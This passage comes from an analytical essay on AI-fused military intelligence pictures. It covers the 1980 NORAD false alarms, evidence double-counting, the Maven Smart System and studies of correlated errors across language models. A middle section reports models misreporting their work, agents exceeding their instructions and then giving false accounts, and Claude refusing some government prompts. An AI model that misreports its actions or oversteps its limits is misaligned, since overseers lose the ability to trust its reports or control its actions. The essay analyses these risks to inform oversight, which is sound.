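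Sensors also produce false signals. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. Officers held them because a sensor had picked up a physical event or someone had changed a sensor's setup. If the conferences came at random times, there was about a 13 percent chance that one would fall within any given half hour, the length of the June 3 alarm. One stray heat source would not look like 2,020 missiles, but Scott Sagan pointed to a more dangerous coincidence, a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

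In June 1980 a false alarm kept spreading through checklists after people had stopped believing it, although Brown had told Carter after the 1979 alarm that the system corrected errors before they could cascade. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents. On June 3 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference 14 minutes after the first false reading and raised it to a more serious level 10 minutes later, even though all the command posts already thought the data were false. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because its procedures required preparations once such a conference began.

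The reconstruction also covers a hypothetical case in which the false display was an AI's assessment of the situation. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD and get a useful answer. In the hypothetical case, the call might settle nothing if NORAD's officers did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A fused picture can also become too confident when all its equipment works. Suppose two ships each send an estimate of an aircraft's east–west position, and both estimates come from the same radar data. The typical error is 10 miles, so each has a variance (average squared error) of 100. The standard rule for combining independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ gives a fused variance P:

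1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Here the calculated variance, P, is 50. That would be correct for two radars with independent errors, but averaging two copies of one estimate gives the same estimate, so the true variance is still 100. The system reports a typical error of about 7 miles when the actual figure is 10.

If the ships exchange their fused estimates and combine them again, the reported variance falls to 25. After five exchanges it is about 3, and the system reports a typical error of less than 2 miles, even though nobody has collected any new data.

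This false confidence makes the system harder to correct. Suppose another radar, with a typical error of 5 miles, now puts the aircraft 10 miles from the fused position. The system should move its estimate 80 percent of the way toward the new report, but it moves only 11 percent because it calculates its own variance as about 3. A more precise radar, with a typical error of 1 mile, could have even less effect, because the matching test described earlier would give a D² of about 24, far above the limit of 6, and the computer would treat the correct report as a different aircraft.

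This is hard to avoid because copies can be difficult to recognize. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists several ways robots' estimates can become correlated. The robots may start from the same assumptions, observe the same things, use the same model of how objects move, or relay one another's information.

In the 1990s Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious remedy called covariance intersection, for use when nobody knows how closely two estimates are related. For two position estimates x₁ and x₂, it gives:

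1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P(ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂)

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the system usually sets it to minimize the fused uncertainty. For positions in two or three dimensions, the variances become matrices. Because the two weights sum to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself adds no confidence. Two variances of 100 give a fused variance of 100 for any ω, however often the ships exchange their results.

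*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that covariance intersection never understates the uncertainty, however correlated the original estimates are, as long as those estimates did not understate their own. That condition matters for intelligence because the method would have stopped repeated reports from Curveball, the fabricator behind the Iraqi germ-truck story, from adding confidence, but it could not have shown that he was lying.

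Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates are independent. Fusing estimates from two independent radars, each with a variance of 100, should give a variance of 50, but this method still gives 100. If the variances are 1 and 4, it keeps the better estimate and discards the other. *State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as if they were fully correlated.

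The loss is smaller when the sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose one radar has a variance of 4 east to west and 100 north to south, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of about 7.7 in each direction. That is twice the 3.8 that would be justified if the radars were independent, but far below the 100 in each radar's weak direction.

A system can keep more precision by recording where its data came from. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck propose an algorithm that tracks dependencies between estimates but requires sending extra data. Forsling and colleagues note that central fusion allows the best possible estimate but creates a single critical point of failure. A central system that keeps the original reports can detect copies that a network passing finished estimates would miss.

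### The path of a wrong label

Labels can gain false confidence in a similar way. Suppose the covered truck at the rail yard carries cement, but an image classifier labels it a missile launcher with 80 percent confidence. A language model summarizes the day's reports and writes that a launcher has arrived, leaving out the percentage. The summary triggers an alert to a brigade, an air wing and an embassy.

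The alert then leads planners to point a satellite at the yard to look for the launcher's support vehicles. If an ordinary fuel truck comes to the yard on one day in five, ten days of photographs have an 89 percent chance of showing at least one. An analyst who expects a launcher may report the fuel truck as part of its convoy. The photograph is new evidence, but the wrong label determined where the satellite was pointed and how the analyst interpreted the image.

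Meanwhile the brigade, the air wing and the embassy each write a report from the summary, and the fusion system takes in all three. The original label made a launcher four times as likely as a cement truck. If the system treats each report as new evidence of the same strength, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1, and its confidence rises from 80 to 99.6 percent. Anyone who doubts that the object is a launcher now has to dispute three reports as well as the photograph. Correcting the classifier's label would not correct those reports.

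Nobody has publicly documented this whole sequence in an AI-fused picture. People have taken each step without AI, but the evidence of software doing so is mostly limited to the original error and the alert.

| Step | Documented among people | Documented in software or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | An operator matched a fighter's signal to an Iranian airliner in 1988 | Patriot software classified a British jet as a missile in 2003 |
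| Summary drops the doubt | The CIA's public report on Iraq left out "we judge" | Inferred |
| Alert reaches many users | The Vincennes's F-14 label reached another ship | NORAD's false warnings in 1979 and 1980 |
| Collection follows the label | Managers told collectors to look for hidden Iraqi weapons | Inferred |
| New reports repeat the summary | The DIA wrote a paper from the CIA's Niger report | Inferred |
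| Repetition looks like confirmation | Allied services vouched for Curveball | Inferred for labels; the arithmetic shows it for positions |

The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 spread at least as far as the alert, but the public accounts do not describe any new intelligence collection or later reports that seemed to confirm it.

### Where the first error comes from

A model that works perfectly can still produce wrong results from bad data. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces it to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. According to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece, CNN reported that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the target database. If so, the system had a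 competing channel, but its users did not act on it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the military's AI targeting system, recommended the site. It also notes that the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and that AI's role is unresolved. The outdated record is therefore much better established than any failure of the AI.

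US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second model could catch a stale record by comparing it with recent photographs, but it would probably approve the same mistake if it read only the same database.

An enemy can also plant bad data. Hart and Goldwater worried that stray data introduced into the warning system before a real attack might leave officers searching for a fault while missiles were on their way. Rather than fake an attack, an enemy who had studied the direct sensor lines might simply cause so many false alarms that officers learned to ignore the screen.

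A defect in a shared model can mislead every unit that uses it, as may have happened to the two Patriot batteries in 2003. But a stable defect repeats the same error, so testers can find it if they think to include images that trigger it, such as images of covered cement trucks.

A software update can give every user a new defect on the same day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Those crashes were obvious, but an update that made a classifier slightly too likely to label objects as launchers would be harder to notice. Every screen would keep running, and comparing screens wouldn't reveal the error because they would all show it. Updating some units later than others would let officers compare the two versions, but the units still waiting would go longer without any real improvements. There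 is no well-documented public case of an update corrupting a military fused picture in this way, so the risk is an inference from how software spreads.

The last origin of error is a model that misreports, which means it gives an account that its own records contradict. For example, it may say that it checked a second source when it did not, or leave out a report that weakens its conclusion. A model that mistakes a cement truck for a launcher is wrong but is not misreporting. A model may misreport because its training rewarded answers that looked complete, or because it is avoiding a restriction on its task. This mainly concerns language models that write summaries, choose what to collect or describe their own work, since a classifier that only assigns labels has little opportunity to misreport.

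In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions, and at least one agent then gave a false account of what it had done. These incidents show that a capable model can misreport its own actions on an ordinary task without being told to. They do not show that a model has misreported intelligence in a fusion system, how often one would do so, or that models misreport in pursuit of a lasting aim. Developers cannot always tell whether an agent was deceptive or merely too persistent.

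Even rare misreporting would matter more in a single picture than in one analyst's work, because the same model may write the summary, answer questions about it and check the reports that follow. Asking the model to explain itself is therefore a poor test. Suppose it writes 10,000 summaries a month and misreports in one of every thousand. Reviewers who compare a random 1 percent of the summaries with the original reports have about a 10 percent chance of catching any of that month's ten false ones. They would do better to check every summary that could lead to a strike or a boarding, and to read the original reports through a channel the model cannot edit, much as the officers in 1980 looked at data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

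## The Maven Smart System as a shared military picture

The US military's flagship fused picture is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to military users, at first to search surveillance footage. The Maven name now covers several AI programs, including some that recognize objects in images. The Smart System is the interface that shows their results on a map alongside other intelligence, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

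US Central Command's deployment drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The system can take in drone video, radar, intercepts, documents and the positions of friendly forces. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a video feed, the software draws a yellow box around it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects the target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by distance, fuel and time, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

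The system has spread quickly. A May 2024 contract was to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026 every combatant command used it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). In September 2026 a Pentagon official said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025, so the total has doubled roughly every seven months. The Marine Corps began a wider licensing arrangement on October 1 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

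On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, he wrote in the memo that the change would bring rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. Both would help people find errors. But a permanent program gives commanders less reason to keep paying for older systems that seem to do the same job. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

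### The systems Maven replaced

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that personnel used to analyze data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In March he had said eight or nine. He did not name the systems either time, and the published descriptions of Maven don't list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many competing channels the military lost.

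Some of the old systems were probably just displays, or tools for passing work along. In March Stanley said that people had been "literally moving detections left and right" between them. According to CSIS, analysts might also have had to consult printouts from terminals in different locations. Copying a detection from one screen to another doesn't add a separate judgment, though the person copying it may notice something odd. But Stanley also said that personnel had used the systems to analyze data, so some of the systems may have supported separate conclusions.

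In the invented case of the covered truck, the loss would depend on what Maven had replaced.

| Old system (invented examples) | What it added | What the military loses by replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| A second viewer for the same drone video | Nothing new about the truck | A duplicate screen |
| A radar terminal with its own operator | A separate reading of different evidence | The operator's judgment, unless someone still reads the radar separately |
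| Another program for identifying vehicles | A different method | The chance that the two programs disagree |

The radar in the second example would still send its data to Maven, so the number of data sources can grow while fewer people interpret them separately.

Maven has also let the military do the same work with fewer people. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff to draw on.

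Most of those 2,000 were probably not judging targets. Suppose 100 of them were, and their errors correlated at 0.2. By the earlier formula, they were equivalent to 4.8 independent judges. Twenty people with the same error correlation are equivalent to 4.2, so cutting the staff loses little. But if all 20 start from the same AI labels and their errors correlate at 0.8, they are equivalent to only 1.2. In that case, the shared labels would reduce independent judgment far more than the staff cuts.

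### What users can see of a disagreement

In a demonstration in March, Stanley showed that users can turn different types of data on and off. An analyst who doubts that the truck is a launcher can look at the radar data without the drone video. This is better than receiving a bare label, as the crew of the USS Sides did in 1988. But the analyst will only check if she already suspects a mistake.

Public descriptions of Maven do not explain whether it alerts users when two sources conflict, whether it shows a model's confidence score, or whether that score stays attached to a target as the target moves toward a strike. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". Synchronization means everyone sees the same label, even if it is wrong. The Pentagon has some reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy who knew what made the software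 flag a launcher could build better decoys.

Human analysts are responsible for checking the AI's labels, and CSIS says that Maven makes this "quick and straightforward". Approving a label is a weaker check than identifying the object before seeing the label. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigor, but it gives figures for speed and staffing, not for how often the judgments were right.

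### Where language models enter

Maven's language models mainly use the labels that its computer-vision models produce. Palantir connects the language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Company documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools. Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload, so an analyst could ask it to summarize a week of reports on the rail yard. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organization's own information, and a third tool lets users build functions based on language models without writing code.

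Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. This could expose a wrong label, for example if a vehicle labeled a launcher drives to a building site every morning. But a model given only the label and the location may treat the label as fact and base its interpretation of the enemy's plans on it.

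In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went to an AI agent, which recommended next steps. In another, Maven took in detections from an outside company's AI system and let users ask questions about them. An outside detector could be a competing channel, but only if Maven keeps the detector's label beside the one from the Pentagon's own model.

Language models also help determine who sees the picture. Maven has a tool for sharing intelligence with foreign partners, with a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search. The tool can also automatically send out material that is cleared for release. NATO allies already use Maven. Faster sharing could give them evidence they would otherwise receive too late, but it also spreads any mistake in that evidence sooner.

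### Gains in speed and doubts about the system

Maven's defenders have a strong argument that the old arrangement left little time for competing analysis. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and about 3 percent analyzing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves about 18 minutes for analysis. If Maven cut the collecting to half the shift, an analyst would have five hours, enough to question a label and look for other explanations. Her commander could instead have her spend that time processing many more targets.

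Previously, no person reviewed much of the data. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. An AI label on a photograph that nobody would have opened adds an assessment without displacing a human one. Stanley also told the audience in September that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets marked.

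The Pentagon prefers to measure success by the number of strikes. According to Harper, Stanley said Maven helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

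Even at this pace, officers could give each target a second reading without seeing Maven's label. At half an hour per target, 342 targets a day would take 171 hours, or the work of about 22 people on eight-hour shifts. The delay could let a mobile launcher escape, but it would rarely matter for a building, such as the school struck in Minab.

Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the timetable for making Maven permanent felt aggressive, but that the system was growing because people like it. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws. Such flaws matter more in a shared system because an intruder could use a single one to mislead many commands. The same official rejected the impression from Stanley's demonstration that AI was running the war.

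Maven may also be less unified than you would expect from its user numbers. People familiar with the program said the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond "fragmented deployments", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. A Pentagon official did not say whether all the combatant commands had the latest version. US Transportation Command describes Maven as one of several tools it uses. The fragmentation frustrates officials who want one network, but it offers some protection because a fault in one command's version may not appear in another's.

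### Replacing the language model

Maven's language tools originally ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The next day American forces were striking Iran, and they reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war.

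A contract dispute had therefore forced everyone who used Maven's language tools to change models, even if the old one was working well. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch, because connecting a model to classified networks takes a lot of work. The computer-vision models that mark targets on the map are separate, so Maven could have kept working without Claude, though with fewer tools.

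In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so, but the tools plausibly kept running.

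Users may still get different answers. Suppose the old and new models each answer 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Their scores would be identical, but they would disagree on 9.5 percent of the questions. Analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and in the meantime they might trust it on questions it tends to get wrong.

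Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down, according to evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The model does not change by itself, and to update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. This evidence does not support Michael's warning in a March memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government did not rebut the evidence and later backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

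A model already in use could therefore change mainly when the Pentagon approves a new version. Beforehand, testers compare the new version's answers with those of earlier models and of people, which is the main protection against new faults.

A model can also refuse the same task for many users at once. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Users can see a refusal and know to find the answer another way, but nothing warns them when a summary omits an awkward report.

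The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. On August 27 the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, one judge in the majority called the model "unpredictable" and the other called it a "black box".

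Changing vendors does not resolve that concern, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not yet decided when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to do so.

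Michael has promised that the Pentagon will "never again" depend on a single model, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their models on classified networks. Having several vendors protects Maven's users if one vendor leaves. It gives them a second opinion only if two models answer the same question, someone compares the answers, and the models tend to make different mistakes.

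## Experiments on whether AI models make the same mistakes

The hope that several AI models will make different mistakes has a precedent in ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

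Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a small anti-missile program that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

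The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. Writing the programs at different universities did not prevent shared failures. One California program failed on all 323 of the tests that one Virginia program failed. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

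The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is also the main objection to recent studies of AI models. They limited their claims because they had tested one small program written by students. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did.

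N-version programming was always expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models write code cheaply. But if one model writes every version, the versions no longer come from separate teams.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question incorrectly. One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the models tested agreed 60 percent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

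When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. In the larger set, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement and a shared design about 8. Accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs. An intelligence service would naturally buy the most accurate models it could find, so it could end up with models that make the same mistakes. Brand names are also a poor guide to which models will make different mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

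These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together. They show whether, after a joint failure, a user would see two different wrong answers, which signal a problem, or the same wrong answer twice, which gives no warning.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, fewer than 1 percent would have got none. An informant's report could similarly be overlooked everywhere if every agency's model ranked it low.

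A majority vote among AI models corrects fewer mistakes when the models make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. The models averaged about 75 percent, so if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 98 percent of the questions. But when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

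At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a correct guess 98.7 percent of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore read too much into this result when they take it as a sign that the group "knows" the answer even though voting does not produce it.

Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and one offered the contradictory answer option "thirty percent (10%)". The missing resolution is more relevant to intelligence work, where every analyst may lack the same document.

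### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to what estimators do. Spiro measured an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which separately answered 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their makers have since replaced all three. The correlations for the three pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average, the three models would be worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

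Some of the questions dated back to 2019, so the results might have been in the models' training data. Without the 27 percent of questions that looked suspicious, the correlation was 0.78.

More seriously, some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both put a coup at 30 percent and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, even if 30 percent was the best forecast anyone could have made. Comparing the models with the human figures does not remove this problem, because those figures come from other research with different questions. The models did share one real fault, which was to expect "yes" too often.

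Spiro also checked whether the models' bias had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict. But they also moved toward the right answer, and after accounting for this, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. The test was weak, with about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy a chatbot, since their average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. Junior analysts working to a deadline may be easier to influence than these forecasters.

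Before ChatGPT existed, people tended to err too high or too low on the same topics as the models. This comparison covered only five topics, but it fits the idea that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a human reviewer may share some of a model's biases even if they have never used it.

Several analysts may also put the same question to the same chatbot. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market in which ten copies of one Llama model bet on which of two answers was true. The copies could disagree because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Their errors still correlated at 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2 percent, and increasing the number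 of copies to 40 did not help.

Models from four different families had an error correlation of 0.40, which would make ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. That is a real improvement, though most of the ten still add very little. The models were small and are now old, and the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the overlap in their errors.

Newer models also seem to make similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted 104 real football matches, and averaging their predictions improved on the typical model's error score by less than 1 percent. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest commercial models made closely matching predictions about world events. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own but the hardest to replace in the best mixed group, because its predictions differed more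 from the others'. One would expect this from Robin Hogarth's result on choosing human experts.

### Hard questions or shared weaknesses

Hard questions can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models never miss an easy question and each independently misses 40 percent of the hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 20 percent of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.25.

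Jo and colleagues, whose adjustment for difficulty removed much of the correlation, used the same data as Kim and colleagues, and Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. Jo and colleagues had to judge a question's difficulty by how the models did on it. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that exposes it looks hard, and the adjustment removes the shared weakness they were trying to measure.

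They demonstrated this with 57 simple programs that predicted people's incomes. Forty used the same method, but those 40 hardly seemed related when the researchers analyzed them alone. Their similarity reappeared when the comparison included programs that used other methods. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. However, the larger set of language models still fell into two clusters, which matched who had built the models better than which subjects they were good at.

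In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) adjusted the main figures for difficulty, unlike Kim and colleagues, Begin and colleagues, Manrique and colleagues, and Spiro. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated a pair as hard if they disagreed about it.

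The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in a simulation with similar error rates and the same mix of easy and hard items but independent mistakes. Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap, or 13.5 percent with a finer difficulty scale. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them (9 percent), with no disagreement to signal the error.

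Kohli also estimated that ten people labeling the same sentences would be worth 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from those the 100 people gave, so the drop to 5.8 comes entirely from some sentences misleading more people than others. It corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.08. Hard sentences in this set therefore make judges fail together, but they account for a small part of the errors the models share.

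People's answers may not reveal which questions are hard only for machines, so the effect of those questions can remain in the correlation. Leaving it there is reasonable because someone relying on several models needs to know about weaknesses the models share.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead asked why some pairs of models share more errors than others on the same questions. They collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers that compress well together have more patterns in common. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were.

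Pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten test sets, which did not overlap with the original prompts. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Every pair faced the same questions, so question difficulty alone cannot explain the link. When Tieman and Markou used writing similarity to pick groups of five models, the groups' majority votes produced about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those of other groups with similar ability.

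### Tests on newer models

Most of these results involve models that companies have since replaced with more accurate ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These are among the most recent models in any published measurement, though OpenAI and Anthropic had newer ones by the end of the year. The models had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a second model would choose correctly in about 40 percent of the cases the first got wrong, compared with 92 percent if their errors were unrelated.

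| Study | Models | Average error correlation | What the group was worth | Allowance for hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3, since replaced | 0.77 | 1.2 | None |
| Begin and colleagues, different families | 4 small, older families | 0.40 | 2.2 for a group of ten | None |
| Kohli | 9, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Disagreement among 100 people |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 recent | 0.56 | 1.4 | Errors of weaker models |

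Hossain and colleagues controlled for difficulty using the pairs that weaker models got wrong. Across six leading models, the average correlation barely changed. This check is limited because the weaker models' errors were almost unrelated to the leading models' errors. It would have missed pairs that are hard only for strong models.

Wrong answers in the reference key could also inflate the figure. If 5 percent of the key were wrong, three models with an apparent error rate of 8 percent would show a correlation of about 0.56 even if their real mistakes were unrelated. The key may well have fewer errors than that. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the key barely affected the result, but they ran this check on weaker models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad reference answers hardly matter. The more accurate the models are, the more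 carefully researchers have to check the key before concluding that the models make the same mistakes.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, thirty estimates from different models would provide only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent, so a faulty answer key does not fully explain it.

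The correlation between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with about 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen is a small number, and if a reference answer was wrong, correct answers would have been marked as errors. But if all 67 models did get a problem wrong, no vote among them could find the right answer.

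Chen also asked the models a set of multiple-choice science questions without the options. On 12.7 percent of them, every model was wrong. With only four options, some model will often pick the right one by luck. Intelligence questions rarely come with a list of answers that is certain to include the right one, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model would get such questions wrong.

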